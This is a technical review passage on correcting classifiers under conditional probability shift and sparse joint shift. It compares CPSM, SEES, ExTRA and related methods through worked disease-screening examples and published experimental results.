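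*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. For every class, the set should contain the true label in, say, 90 percent of cases. The sets should also be small, because returning all labels every time would meet this target but be useless.

Like the example of cats and dogs, their proof uses two target populations with identical features. A class occurs only where the classifier recognises it easily in the first population, but also where the classifier gives it a low score in the second. If a method without target labels includes the class in its prediction sets often enough for the second population, those sets are larger than necessary for the first.

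The proof allows any shift, so it does not rule out guarantees under label shift, covariate shift or another assumption that links the two populations. CPS is such an assumption, but any guarantee based on it depends on the invariance holding.

Even with a suitable assumption, a developer may not know whether a correction will help. Choi adjusted a model's predictions for an estimated shift that could depend on both features and label. In a simulation with a correct shift model and informative features, the adjustment made prediction sets about 30 percent shorter, and they still contained the true answer at nearly the intended rate. In a simulated classification task, and in a regression task with uninformative features, the adjusted sets missed the true answer much more often than intended. On real data, the adjustment gave no consistent benefit. Choi considers it an open problem to decide,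 without target labels, when to make the adjustment.

### What a few target labels add

With some target labels, a developer can test the invariance itself. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) introduces DetectShift, which tests for changes in several distributions, including p(x|y) and p(y|x). DetectShift trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence for features and labels together, minus the divergence for labels alone, measures the change in p(x|y).

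To test whether this change could be due to chance, DetectShift shuffles the "source" and "target" tags among cases with the same label and repeats the calculation many times. If the distribution of features within each class has not changed, the test raises a false alarm no more often than the chosen rate, for instance 5 percent. The test for p(y|x) has a weaker guarantee because it also depends on an accurate estimate of that probability.

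Maia Polo and colleagues do not test p(x|y,z), but their method can do so if the developer replaces the label with the combination of label and attribute. The method then shuffles data within each group, such as old people who are ill. In the screening example, if the source rate is known exactly, a simple test would need about 85 labelled cases of ill old people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall in their symptom rate from 0.9 to 0.8. Half of the old people are ill, so doctors would have to diagnose about 170 old people to find that many cases. Finding no violation in a much smaller sample is weak evidence for CPS.

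Han and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed to guarantee coverage in every class. For 90 percent coverage in each of two classes, with 95 percent confidence, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled target cases per class before it can return anything more useful than a set containing both labels. If 30 percent of the population is ill, finding 42 ill people takes about 140 diagnoses. The number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error in the classifier's thresholds, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

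Labels from several source populations can partly replace target labels. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that enough variation between labelled sources can make more general shifts identifiable. Their theorem requires more than twice as many source populations as hidden variables just to recover the hidden variables relevant to the label, so four hidden variables would require at least nine sources. With only two labelled hospitals, a developer can still check whether ill people of the same age have different symptoms at each. If they do, the developer has reason to doubt that a third hospital will satisfy CPS.

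## Estimating the new dependence with the EM algorithm

Solving one equation per stratum is easy when the attribute has two values and the only other feature is a single symptom. It becomes impractical when the other features are hundreds of laboratory readings, or when the attribute is age in years and each stratum holds a handful of patients. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk propose the Conditional Probability Shift Model (CPSM), which handles both difficulties by modeling q(y|z) with a regression and estimating the coefficients with the EM algorithm.

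### Inputs and steps

CPSM needs two models trained on the labelled source data, plus the unlabelled target data. The first model can be any classifier that outputs probabilities, and it gives p(y|x,z). The second is a regression of the label on the attribute, and it gives p(y|z). Each case in the target data has an attribute z and remaining features x.

The regression is multinomial logistic regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes. With two classes, it makes the log-odds of illness a linear function of the attribute:

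log [q(ill|z) / q(healthy|z)] = α + β × z

With K classes, one class serves as the reference and each of the others has its own α and β. CPSM starts from a guess at these coefficients, for which the source values are a natural choice, and repeats two steps:

- expectation: q(y|x,z) ∝ p(y|x,z) × q(y|z) / p(y|z), for each target case
- maximisation: refit α and β by regressing these probabilities on z, as if they were fractional labels

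The expectation step applies the posterior correction formula, with the current guess in place of the unknown disease rates. As with MLLS, the last expectation step gives the corrected posteriors.

The invariance lets CPSM avoid modelling the symptoms or images themselves. The log-likelihood of a target case with a known label is the sum of log q(z), log q(y|z) and log q(x|y,z). Fitting the coefficients only requires maximising the regression term, log q(y|z), because q(z) does not depend on them and, under CPS, q(x|y,z) equals p(x|y,z), which does not depend on them either.

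### The age example, round by round

In the example with two age groups, 60 percent of old people and 15 percent of young people in the target population have the symptom. Starting from the source rates, the first expectation step gives the source posteriors, which for old people are 0.667 with the symptom and 0.087 without it. Averaging these over all old people raises their estimated disease rate from 0.40 to 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.087 = 0.435. For young people the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.1, so their estimated rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.175. The next expectation step uses these new rates, and the estimates move further.

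| Round | Disease rate, old | Disease rate, young |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.473 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.101 |

The estimates converge to the true rates, 0.5 for old people and 0.1 for young people. If z is 1 for old people and 0 for young people, α moves from −1.39 to −2.20 and β from 0.98 to 2.20. In the fourth round, the estimated rate among the young drops below one seventh, so the decision for young people with the symptom changes from ill to healthy.

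The estimated disease rate converges faster for the old because their symptom is more informative. Near the solution, each round removes 37.5 percent of the remaining error for the old and 17.6 percent for the young. An unlabelled case also gives these same percentages of the information that a labelled case gives about the disease rate. This is why, in the previous section, 500 unlabelled old people gave about as much information as 190 diagnoses, and 500 unlabelled young people about as much as 90.

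EM is therefore slow when the data carry little information. Suppose again that 35 percent of ill old people and 30 percent of healthy old people have the symptom, and that half of the old people in the target population are ill. Each round removes 0.3 percent of the remaining error. After 500 rounds, the number Teisseyre and Mielniczuk use in their experiments, about a quarter of the error would remain. A developer who stopped after 20 rounds because the estimate had barely moved would wrongly conclude that the disease rate had not changed.

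### What the regression adds

With two age groups, the regression has two coefficients for two disease rates, so it places no constraint on the rates. With more strata, it has fewer coefficients than rates, so the estimate for each stratum also draws on data from the others. For example, five yes-or-no attributes define 32 strata, but the regression has only six coefficients. If the regression uses age in years, two coefficients cover every age.

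The regression relies on an assumption about the form of the new dependence. Suppose there are four equally large groups, old and young men and women, and the target disease rate is 50 percent among old men and 10 percent in the other three groups. A regression with one coefficient for age and one for sex cannot represent this, because age then multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both sexes. Even with every target label available, the best fit would be 44 percent for old men, 16 percent for old women and for young men, and 4 percent for young women. Adding a term for the product of age and sex solves the problem, but adding more such terms brings back the small-sample trouble that the regression was meant to avoid.

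Unlike Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, Cheng and colleagues measure the uncertainty of their estimates. Their log-odds offset is also linear in the attribute. In the simulation described earlier, with 500 source and 500 target cases, they computed 95 percent confidence intervals for the target prior by refitting on resampled data. The intervals contained the true prior of 0.4 in 94 percent of runs and were 0.16 wide on average. The single numbers that CPSM returns are probably about as uncertain in samples of that size, and a developer could check this by resampling in the same way.

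### What the likelihood guarantees

No round of CPSM lowers the likelihood of the observed target features. Each expectation step produces a function that, up to an added constant, equals the log-likelihood at the current coefficients and never exceeds it elsewhere. The maximisation step maximises this function, so the new coefficients cannot have a lower likelihood than the current ones.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk also show that if the coefficients stay within a bounded range, every limit of the sequence is a stationary point, where a small change in the coefficients has no first-order effect on the likelihood. This condition can fail in practice. If only 9 percent of the young people in a target sample had the symptom, less than the 10 percent expected if all were healthy, the best-fitting disease rate would be zero and α would drift towards minus infinity.

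A stationary point need not be the best one. For label shift, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* could rule out inferior solutions because the log-likelihood is concave in the class shares. That argument does not carry over to CPSM's coefficients. Each target case contributes

log [sum over y of w(y) × exp(α(y) + β(y) × z)] − log [sum over y of exp(α(y) + β(y) × z)]

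where w(y) = p(y|x,z)/p(y|z), and α and β are zero for the reference class. Both logarithms are convex functions of the coefficients, and a difference of convex functions can have several peaks. Each maximisation step is a concave problem with a well-defined answer, but the sequence of steps may still end on a lower peak.

This risk disappears when the attribute has two values, because the disease rates can then vary freely and the log-likelihood is concave in them. With age in years, or several attributes without product terms, a developer can start CPSM from several guesses and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

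### When the source model is miscalibrated

The proofs assume that p(y|x,z) and p(y|z) are known. In practice both are estimates, and EM turns their errors into apparent shifts. If the source model gives young people with the symptom a posterior of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.6, and is right about everyone else, CPSM estimates a disease rate of 16.8 percent among the young in the target population, when the true rate is 10 percent. With new data from the source population, it estimates that the rate among the young has risen from 20 to 26.4 percent, although nothing has shifted.

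The false alarm arises because the regression estimates the source disease rate among the young at 20 percent, while the classifier's own posteriors average 22 percent. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* recommends using the average prediction as the source prior under label shift, and this also works within each stratum. Replacing p(ill|young) = 0.20 by 0.22 removes the false alarm and lowers the target estimate to 13.1 percent. But the corrected posterior for young people with the symptom is still 0.55 instead of 0.40, so the decision for them remains wrong.

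Researchers disagree about how far to trust EM under label shift when the classifier is imperfect. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) argues that with a poor estimate of the posterior, EM no longer even approximates maximum likelihood, and that calibration only partly fixes this. Garg and colleagues are more reassuring, since their proof requires calibration but not accurate posteriors for individual cases. In their example with two overlapping bell curves, however, the error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the true shift, so a flawed classifier does the most damage when correction is most needed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original EM paper also assumed a reasonably accurate classifier, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

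CPSM requires the classifier to be calibrated within each stratum. A classifier can be calibrated over the whole source population and still bias both estimates if it overestimates illness among the young and underestimates it among the old.

### When logistic regression is the right source model

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk use logistic regression as the source classifier in most of their experiments, and they justify it with a special case. Suppose p(y|z) follows a multinomial regression with coefficients ω₀(k) and ω(k) for class k, and the remaining features follow a normal distribution with independent components of unit variance and mean

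Mz + a(k)

The matrix M describes how the attribute moves the features, and the vector a(k) how class k moves them. The log-ratio of the densities for class k and the reference class K is half the difference between two squared distances:

½|x − Mz − a(K)|² − ½|x − Mz − a(k)|² = (a(k) − a(K)) · (x − Mz) + ½(|a(K)|² − |a(k)|²)

The square of x − Mz appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves an expression linear in x and z. Adding the log-odds from the regression gives

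log [p(k|x,z) / p(K|x,z)] = (a(k) − a(K)) · x + [ω(k) − Mᵀ(a(k) − a(K))] · z + c(k)

c(k) = ω₀(k) + ½(|a(K)|² − |a(k)|²)

The posterior is therefore a multinomial logistic regression on x and z together. The published formula mistakenly repeats ω(k) and one constant in every term of the denominator, where each term should use the ω and c of its own class.

A small case shows what the correction does to such a model. Let x be the intensity of a symptom, which illness raises by 1 and old age by 0.5, and take the disease rates from the age example. The log-odds of illness are

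- in the source population: x + 0.48z − 1.89
- in the target population: x + 1.70z − 2.70

The shift changes the intercept and the coefficient of age. The coefficient of the symptom stays the same because a given intensity still provides the same evidence. This holds for any source model of this kind, so correcting a logistic regression with CPSM means replacing its intercept and its coefficients for z.

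The derivation requires illness to shift the features by the same amount at every age. The yes-or-no symptom in the running example doesn't meet this requirement, because illness multiplies the odds of the symptom by 21 among the old and 13.5 among the young. A logistic regression would need the product of age and symptom as an extra input to fit those posteriors exactly. It would also need squared terms if the spread of the features differs between classes.

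### The same result from MLLS in each stratum

When the attribute has two values, CPSM reduces to a much simpler procedure. A logistic regression fitted without a penalty on its coefficients satisfies two equations. The sum of the fitted probabilities equals the sum of the labels over all cases, and the same is true over the cases with z = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that it is also true over the cases with z = 0. In CPSM the labels are the fractional ones from the expectation step, so the maximisation step sets

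new q(ill|z) = average of q(ill|x,z) over the target cases in stratum z

This is the maximisation step of MLLS, applied to one stratum. The expectation steps also match, because MLLS run on old people alone would multiply their posteriors by the ratio of the new disease rate in that group to the previous one. The two procedures therefore give identical numbers in every round if they start from the same guess.

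The equivalence extends to any categorical attribute if the regression has a separate coefficient for every stratum. It fails if the maximisation step stops early or penalises large coefficients, or if the regression shares coefficients across strata. Asiaee and Aryan's EM estimate of a separate prior for each demographic group is the same as the stratified procedure. Tasche notes that one of his proofs yields a conditional version of the confusion-matrix method.

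A developer with one yes-or-no attribute can thus split the data by that attribute and run existing label-shift software on each group. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk compare CPSM with MLLS run on the whole population, but not with MLLS run on each group. In their hospital experiments, which all use a single attribute with two values, running MLLS on each group should give the same results as CPSM, up to numerical error. The gap they report there between CPSM and MLLS therefore measures the benefit of treating the groups separately and doesn't show that the regression itself helps.

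### Artificial data

Their artificial data do give the regression something to do. The attribute z consists of five variables, either yes-or-no or normally distributed. In the source population the positive class makes up 5 percent of cases whatever the value of z. In the target population, the log-odds of the positive class are

θ₀ + k × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)

The parameter k sets the strength of the new link, and θ₀ is chosen to give a target prior of 5, 30, 50 or 80 percent. The remaining features are ten normal variables. The label raises the mean of one of them by one standard deviation, five others are noisy copies of the attributes, and four are pure noise.

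Varying the two settings produces four cases:

- With k = 0 and a constant prior, nothing shifts, and all the methods perform about equally well.
- With k = 0 and a new prior, label shift holds. The corrections beat the uncorrected classifier, by more as the prior moves further from 5 percent.
- With k above 0 and a constant prior, only the link changes. CPSM has a clear advantage.
- With k above 0 and a new prior, both change, and CPSM again leads.

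SEES also outperformed BBSC and MLLS in both cases with a changed link. It reweights the source data under the broader assumption of sparse joint shift. With the strongest link, k = 5, CPSM had the best balanced accuracy at every sample size tested. The uncorrected classifier's probabilities did not get closer to the truth with more data.

These tests suit CPSM because the target rates follow the regression it fits and the features satisfy the conditions under which logistic regression is the right source model. The largest shift, k = 5, is also extreme, since each yes-or-no attribute that is present multiplies the odds of the positive class by about 148. With a target prior of 50 percent, a rule that only counts the attributes would be right about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for a rule that uses only the one feature that is informative about the label in the source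 population. Most of the possible gain from a correction therefore comes from detecting that z, which was uninformative in the source data, now nearly determines the label.

### Hospital records

For a more realistic test, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk used MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients. Their version covers 33,166 patients and 308 numerical features, mostly laboratory readings. They predicted four groups of diagnoses: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes, kidney disease, and disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance. The share of patients with each diagnosis ranged from 7 to 38 percent. The attribute was either gender or age, split at 60.

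They created the shifts by sampling. In the source data, the disease rate was the same in both strata, at 5, 10 or 20 percent. In the target data, it stayed the same among younger patients (or women) and was 30, 50 or 70 percentage points higher among older patients (or men). The next table gives the balanced accuracy for the largest rise, with age as the attribute and logistic regression as the source classifier. ExTRA, another reweighting method, allows the features and the label to shift together.

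| Source rate and disease | Uncorrected | ExTRA | BBSC | MLLS | SEES | CPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, COPD | 0.508 | 0.587 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.796 |
| 5%, diabetes | 0.548 | 0.544 | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| 5%, kidney | 0.602 | 0.663 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.885 |
| 5%, fluid | 0.509 | 0.563 | 0.595 | 0.619 | 0.543 | 0.759 |
| 20%, COPD | 0.582 | 0.546 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
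| 20%, diabetes | 0.631 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.707 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| 20%, kidney | 0.738 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| 20%, fluid | 0.569 | 0.612 | 0.666 | 0.661 | 0.862 | 0.850 |

At a source rate of 5 percent, CPSM leads by a wide margin. For COPD it reaches 0.796, compared with 0.626 for MLLS, 0.608 for SEES and 0.508 for the uncorrected classifier, which is hardly better than guessing. The rise from 0.508 to 0.626 has nothing to do with age and comes from MLLS's better threshold alone. Correcting each age group separately adds the remaining 0.17.

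In the 36 combinations of disease, source rate and shift, CPSM had the highest balanced accuracy in 28 and SEES in the other 8. Those 8 were all at a source rate of 20 percent, and they included every case at that rate where the disease rate rose by 50 points or more. The pattern was similar with gender as the attribute, where CPSM was highest in 29 combinations and SEES in 7. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk do not explain why SEES does better at the higher source rate.

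They also measured how far each method's probabilities were from those of a model trained on labelled target data. In the COPD setting with a source rate of 5 percent and a rise of 70 points, the average difference was 0.299 for the uncorrected classifier, 0.270 for MLLS, 0.221 for SEES and 0.106 for CPSM. BBSC did worse than no correction, at 0.505. With a source rate of 20 percent and the same rise, SEES was closest at 0.033, followed by CPSM at 0.067.

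### Neural networks and running time

CPSM lost its lead when the source classifier was a neural network. With age as the attribute, SEES had the higher balanced accuracy in 19 of the 36 settings, CPSM in 16, and they tied in one. CPSM's probabilities still had the smallest error in most settings.

The correction also helped the network less than it helped logistic regression in the hardest setting, COPD with a source rate of 5 percent and a rise of 70 points. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.579 to 0.622 for the network and from 0.508 to 0.796 for logistic regression. The average error of the network's probabilities fell only from 0.309 to 0.271.

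Miscalibration is a likely reason, since Teisseyre and Mielniczuk describe no calibration step and large networks trained on few positive cases tend to be overconfident. In this setting, the true correction multiplies an older patient's odds of illness by 57, which raises a calibrated posterior of 0.05 to 0.75. If an overconfident network gave the same patient 0.0001 instead, the same correction would raise it only to 0.006. Calibrating the network on held-out source data, which is standard practice with MLLS, would test this explanation.

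On the hospital data with logistic regression, the whole procedure took 0.12 seconds with MLLS, 91 seconds with CPSM and 429 seconds with SEES. With a neural network, the times were 159, 248 and 645 seconds, but 158 seconds of each went to training the network. CPSM itself therefore takes about 90 seconds with either classifier, because it runs repeated regressions to estimate two disease rates. Averaging within each stratum would give those rates in a fraction of a second. The time for the regressions is easier to justify when the attribute has many values.

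### How much the hospital results prove

Sampling patients by diagnosis and age guarantees that the CPS assumption holds. The experiments therefore show how well the methods estimate such a shift from real, complicated features, but not how CPSM would perform between two actual hospitals, where different equipment or admission policies could change the readings of patients with the same age and diagnosis.

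The source data are also unusual because the disease is equally common in both strata. A classifier trained on them learns no link between age and disease, so the correction only has to add one. In the running example, and in most real populations, the link already exists and then strengthens, weakens or reverses. The theory gives no reason to expect CPSM to fail in such cases, but the hospital experiments do not test them.

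The prior rises in every hospital experiment, so none of them tests the case that best distinguishes CPS from label shift, in which the link changes and the prior stays constant. The evidence for CPSM's advantage in that case comes entirely from the artificial data.

All the shifts are large. The smallest multiplies the odds of disease in the affected stratum by 4 and the largest by 57, compared with 1.5 and 4/9 in the running example. After a shift of that size, the attribute alone is a strong predictor. Suppose the two age groups are equally large in the COPD setting where 5 percent of younger and 75 percent of older target patients are ill. Classifying everyone over 60 as ill and everyone else as healthy would correctly identify 94 percent of the ill and 79 percent of the healthy, a balanced accuracy of 0.86. If 70 percent of the patients were over 60, the balanced accuracy would be 0.80.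 Teisseyre and Mielniczuk do not report the age mix of their target samples, but CPSM's 0.796 is no better than this rule in either case. A developer could not choose the rule without first learning that the disease had become concentrated in older patients, which is what CPSM estimates. Still, the score is little evidence of how well the corrected classifier combines age with the laboratory readings, and milder shifts would test that better.

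The inventors of CPSM ran all of these comparisons themselves, using the public implementations of the other methods. No independent test of CPSM appears to exist. *Entropic Projection Alignment* tested SEES independently, and its own method outperformed SEES.

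## Correcting by reweighting the source data

CPSM leaves the source data as they are and adjusts the classifier's output. Another family of corrections gives each source case a weight, so that the weighted source data resemble the target population. Weights for covariate shift fail under CPS because they treat ill and healthy people with the same features alike. The correct weight under CPS depends on the label and the attribute:

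w(z,y) = q(z,y) / p(z,y)

The remaining features drop out of this ratio because their distribution given label and attribute is the same in both populations.

The target labels are missing, but the weighted source data must still reproduce the target features. In the example with two age groups, 180 ill and 90 healthy old people in the source population have the symptom, while 20 ill and 210 healthy ones do not. The target population has 300 old people with the symptom and 200 without it, so the weights for the old must satisfy

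- 180 × w(old,ill) + 90 × w(old,healthy) = 300
- 20 × w(old,ill) + 210 × w(old,healthy) = 200

The solution is 1.25 for the ill and 0.83 for the healthy. Two similar equations for the young give 0.5 and 1.125. In the weighted data, the 60 ill young people with the symptom count as 30 and the 40 healthy ones as 45. A classifier trained on these data therefore learns the true target posterior of 0.4.

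### Retraining or rescaling

A developer can also apply the weights without retraining, by multiplying each source posterior by w(z,y) and dividing by the sum of these products over all labels. This gives the same result as the posterior correction formula, because w(z,y) differs from q(y|z)/p(y|z) only by the factor q(z)/p(z), which is the same for every label and cancels in the division.

With limited data, retraining can be less precise because a few cases with large weights dominate. The effective sample size measures this. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the age example, 1,000 weighted source cases have an effective sample size of about 950. But suppose the disease rate among old people rises from 5 to 75 percent, as in some of the hospital experiments, and their share of the population stays the same. Each ill old person then has a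 weight of 15 and each healthy one 0.26, so 1,000 old source patients have an effective sample size of only about 88. If the rate rises from 20 to 90 percent, it is about 246. This could be one reason SEES did better in those experiments when the source rate was higher, if the comparison used its weights for retraining.

### The objective of SEES

In the calculation above, the developer knows that age is the attribute. SEES, the method of Chen and colleagues, has to find the attribute as well as the weights. It looks for a small set of features z and weights w(z,y) that

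minimise D(q(x,z), sum over y of w(z,y) × p(x,z,y))

where z contains at most m features and D measures how much two distributions differ. The first distribution is that of the target features, and the second is that of the weighted source features.

The limit on z corresponds to the assumption of sparse joint shift, because the remaining features keep their distribution exactly when the weight depends only on z and the label. If both distributions are known and the shift is identifiable, the minimum gives the true weights. Chen and colleagues propose separate versions of the method for continuous and discrete features.

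### Continuous features

SEES-c uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions, as its measure D. Because p(x,z,y) = p(x,z) × p(y|x,z), minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

average over target cases of log [sum over y of w(z,y) × p(y|x,z)]

SEES-c therefore doesn't need a model of how symptoms or laboratory readings arise. It takes p(y|x,z) from the source classifier, so a miscalibrated classifier distorts SEES-c's weights just as it distorts CPSM's estimates.

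To search for z, SEES-c starts with weights that can depend on every feature. Each weight is a sum of simple functions of the features, with non-negative coefficients that differ between labels, and the weights must average one over the source data. For each feature, SEES-c takes the square root of the sum of the feature's squared coefficients. It adds up these roots, multiplies the total by a constant η and subtracts the result from the average it maximizes. This penalty tends to set all the coefficients of an unhelpful feature to zero together. The published formula adds the penalty, which is evidently a sign error because it would reward weights that depend on more features.

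In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used each continuous feature's value as its function. With non-negative coefficients, a weight built this way can never fall as the feature rises. But in the age example, the weight for healthy people falls from 1.125 for the young to 0.83 for the old. A developer who records age in years would have to add a decreasing function, such as 100 minus age. Age groups avoid this problem because each group has its own coefficient.

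SEES-c and CPSM coincide when the developer already knows the attribute, drops the penalty and gives every stratum its own coefficients, because both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the disease rates. In the age example, both would return rates of 50 and 10 percent.

### Discrete features

SEES-d tries every set of m features as z and compares tables of frequencies. For each candidate z, it considers every larger set v that contains z and has 2m features. It then chooses the weights that minimise

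sum over all v and ŷ of [q(v,ŷ) − sum over y of w(z,y) × p(v,ŷ,y)]²

where ŷ is the class that the source classifier predicts. The candidate with the smallest total wins.

Suppose m is one and age is the true attribute. When SEES-d tries sex as z, one of its tables includes both age and sex, which can expose the mismatch. This is why the tables contain twice as many features as z. Including the prediction ŷ gives even a small table information about the label.

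For a fixed candidate, the weights can be found by linear regression, but the number of candidates grows quickly with m. With 23 features, there are 23 candidates if m is one and 1,771 if m is three.

Chen and colleagues prove that SEES-d finds the right features with high probability if it has enough data, the shift is an exact sparse joint shift with bounded weights, and the predictions carry enough information about the label. They also state in their theorem that the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data would halve it. However, their proof gives this rate for the squared error, which guarantees only that sixteen times as much data halves the error.

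### Estimating a change in accuracy

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk used SEES to correct predictions when they compared it with CPSM. Chen and colleagues had not designed it for that purpose, and they left open how to develop models that withstand sparse joint shift.

To estimate the change in the error rate, SEES computes

average over source cases of (w(z,y) − 1) × error

where the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. In the age example, the changes per 1,000 people are +5 errors for the old and ill, −15 for the old and healthy, −20 for the young and ill, and +5 for the young and healthy. They add up to 25 fewer errors, which matches the true fall from 0.19 to 0.165.

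SEES then identifies the features behind the change. SEES-d returns the candidate set it selected, and SEES-c returns the m features that contribute most to the penalty.

### Tests with simulated shifts

Chen and colleagues first tested SEES on simulated shifts in data on bank customers, credit card defaults and COVID-19 tests. They compared it with BBSE, which is the estimation step of BBSC, and with KLIEP, which estimates weights for covariate shift.

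One of the COVID-19 experiments is a clear case of CPS. In the source data, 40 percent of tests were positive among both young and old people. In the target data, 50 percent were positive among the young and 80 percent among the old. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES-d estimated a change of 16.7 points and correctly selected age, while BBSE estimated 26.3 points and KLIEP 1.6.

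The mean squared error of the weights was 0.002 for SEES-d, 0.144 for BBSE and 0.573 for KLIEP. BBSE would have had an error of about 0.1 even with a perfect estimate of the new prior, because it gives the young and the old the same weights.

Another experiment on the COVID-19 data compared three types of shift and included DLU, a method that computes weights from a classifier trained to distinguish source from target cases. The table gives each method's typical error, in percentage points, when estimating the change in accuracy. Each figure is the square root of the published squared error.

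| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift | Joint shift of age and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| DLU | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

Each of the other methods fails badly on at least one type of shift, while neither version of SEES is off by more than 4.4 points. But under covariate shift DLU is about three times as accurate as SEES-c, so the broader assumption reduces accuracy when a narrower one holds.

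More data reduced the errors of both versions of SEES but hardly changed those of BBSE and KLIEP, which come mainly from a wrong assumption. The errors of SEES grew slowly as the number of shifted features rose from zero to three. SEES-d requires the developer to choose m, but when three features had shifted, values from two to five worked about equally well.

SEES-d was less stable than SEES-c. When Chen and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 case study 200 times, the standard deviation of the estimate was almost 6 percentage points for SEES-d and about 0.4 points for SEES-c. An error of almost 6 points is large for a change of 15.5 points, although they call SEES-d's variance of 0.0033 small.

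### Tests with real shifts

Chen and colleagues studied natural shifts using US census data. They predicted employment and income across states, and insurance coverage in Iowa across 2014, 2016 and 2018. With gradient-boosted trees, a standard model for tabular data, the errors in the estimated change in accuracy were as follows, in percentage points.

| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
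| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 66 percent, compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance task. BBSE did much better than KLIEP on that task, and SEES-c's error was only 19 percent lower than BBSE's.

The experiments also covered neural networks and decision trees, for a total of nine combinations of task and model. In all nine, the error of SEES-c was 7 to 70 percent lower than that of the better of BBSE and KLIEP. SEES-d had a higher error than one of them in three combinations.

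These results are good evidence that SEES-c can estimate overall accuracy after a real shift. They are weaker evidence that its weights would correct individual predictions, because errors in different groups can cancel in an average. They also don't show that SEES selected the right features, since nobody knows which features shifted in the census data.

### Why a good fit does not identify the attribute

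SEES selects the features whose weights best reproduce the target data. In his 2023 paper on sparse joint shift, Tasche objects that a better fit does not mean those features are the right ones. For example, weights computed by assuming covariate shift always fit the target data exactly, whether or not that assumption is true.

If SEES takes the symptom as z in the age example, the equations have an exact solution, but it gives healthy people with the symptom an impossible weight of −2.5. SEES-c requires non-negative coefficients, so it would reject this solution. But Chen and colleagues describe the fitting step of SEES-d as a plain linear regression, which would accept it. In the earlier variation, where the disease rate among the old rises only from 40 to 42 percent, even non-negative weights based on the symptom fit perfectly.

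Tasche also objects that SEES-d compares different candidates on different tables. If sparse joint shift holds exactly, this does no harm, because with unlimited data the right candidate has no mismatch. If it holds only approximately, every candidate has some mismatch and the totals are not comparable, so a candidate could be chosen because its tables have more cells. For example, misplacing 10 percent of the cases in a table adds 0.02 to the sum of squares if the error involves two cells, but only 0.002 if it is spread evenly over twenty.

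He suggests that, because of his nesting result, a search needs to consider only sets that leave out a single feature. With 23 features, this means 23 candidate sets of 22 features each, however many features have shifted. This shortens the search but makes estimation much harder, because 22 yes-or-no features define more than four million strata.

His other suggestion, to match only the attribute and the predicted class, reduces to the confusion-matrix method within each stratum, and the attribute still has to be found.

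### Exponential tilting

ExTRA, introduced in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022), does not search for a small set of features. Instead, the developer chooses a list of statistics T, such as age or several laboratory readings, and ExTRA assumes that the logarithm of the weight is linear in them:

w(x,z,y) = exp(α(y) + θ(y) · T(x,z))

Each label has its own intercept α and coefficients θ. If T contains only the attribute, the weight formula is the one Cheng and colleagues use. If T also includes other features, their distribution given label and attribute may change too, so ExTRA can allow shifts that CPS rules out. If α and θ are the same for every label, the weight depends only on the features, as under covariate shift.

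ExTRA needs labelled source data, unlabelled target data and a source classifier that outputs probabilities. It estimates α and θ by maximum likelihood. Under the method's theoretical assumptions, the estimated weights converge to their true values as both samples grow. The developer can use the weights to fine-tune a model or to estimate the model's performance on the target data.

The choice of T matters because unlabelled data can determine only a limited number of parameters. In the age example, the target data provide four frequencies, one for each combination of age and symptom. ExTRA has four parameters and recovers the correct weights when T contains only age, but adding the symptom to T gives it six parameters, so many different shifts fit equally well.

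### Factorizable joint shift

He and co-authors proposed factorizable joint shift as another way to let features and labels change together. It assumes that the weight is the product of a feature part and a label part:

w(x,z,y) = a(x,z) × b(y)

If b is constant, this is covariate shift, and if a is constant, it is label shift. In general, it is a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

This may seem broad enough to include CPS, but usually it is not. The feature part is the same for every label, so it cancels in the posterior:

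q(y|x,z) ∝ b(y) × p(y|x,z)

Factorizable joint shift therefore multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same number, b(ill)/b(healthy), but the age example requires a factor of 1.5 for the old and 4/9 for the young. Factorizable joint shift covers CPS only when the factor is the same in every stratum. It also includes changes that CPS excludes, because a(x,z) can change how common a symptom is among ill people of the same age.

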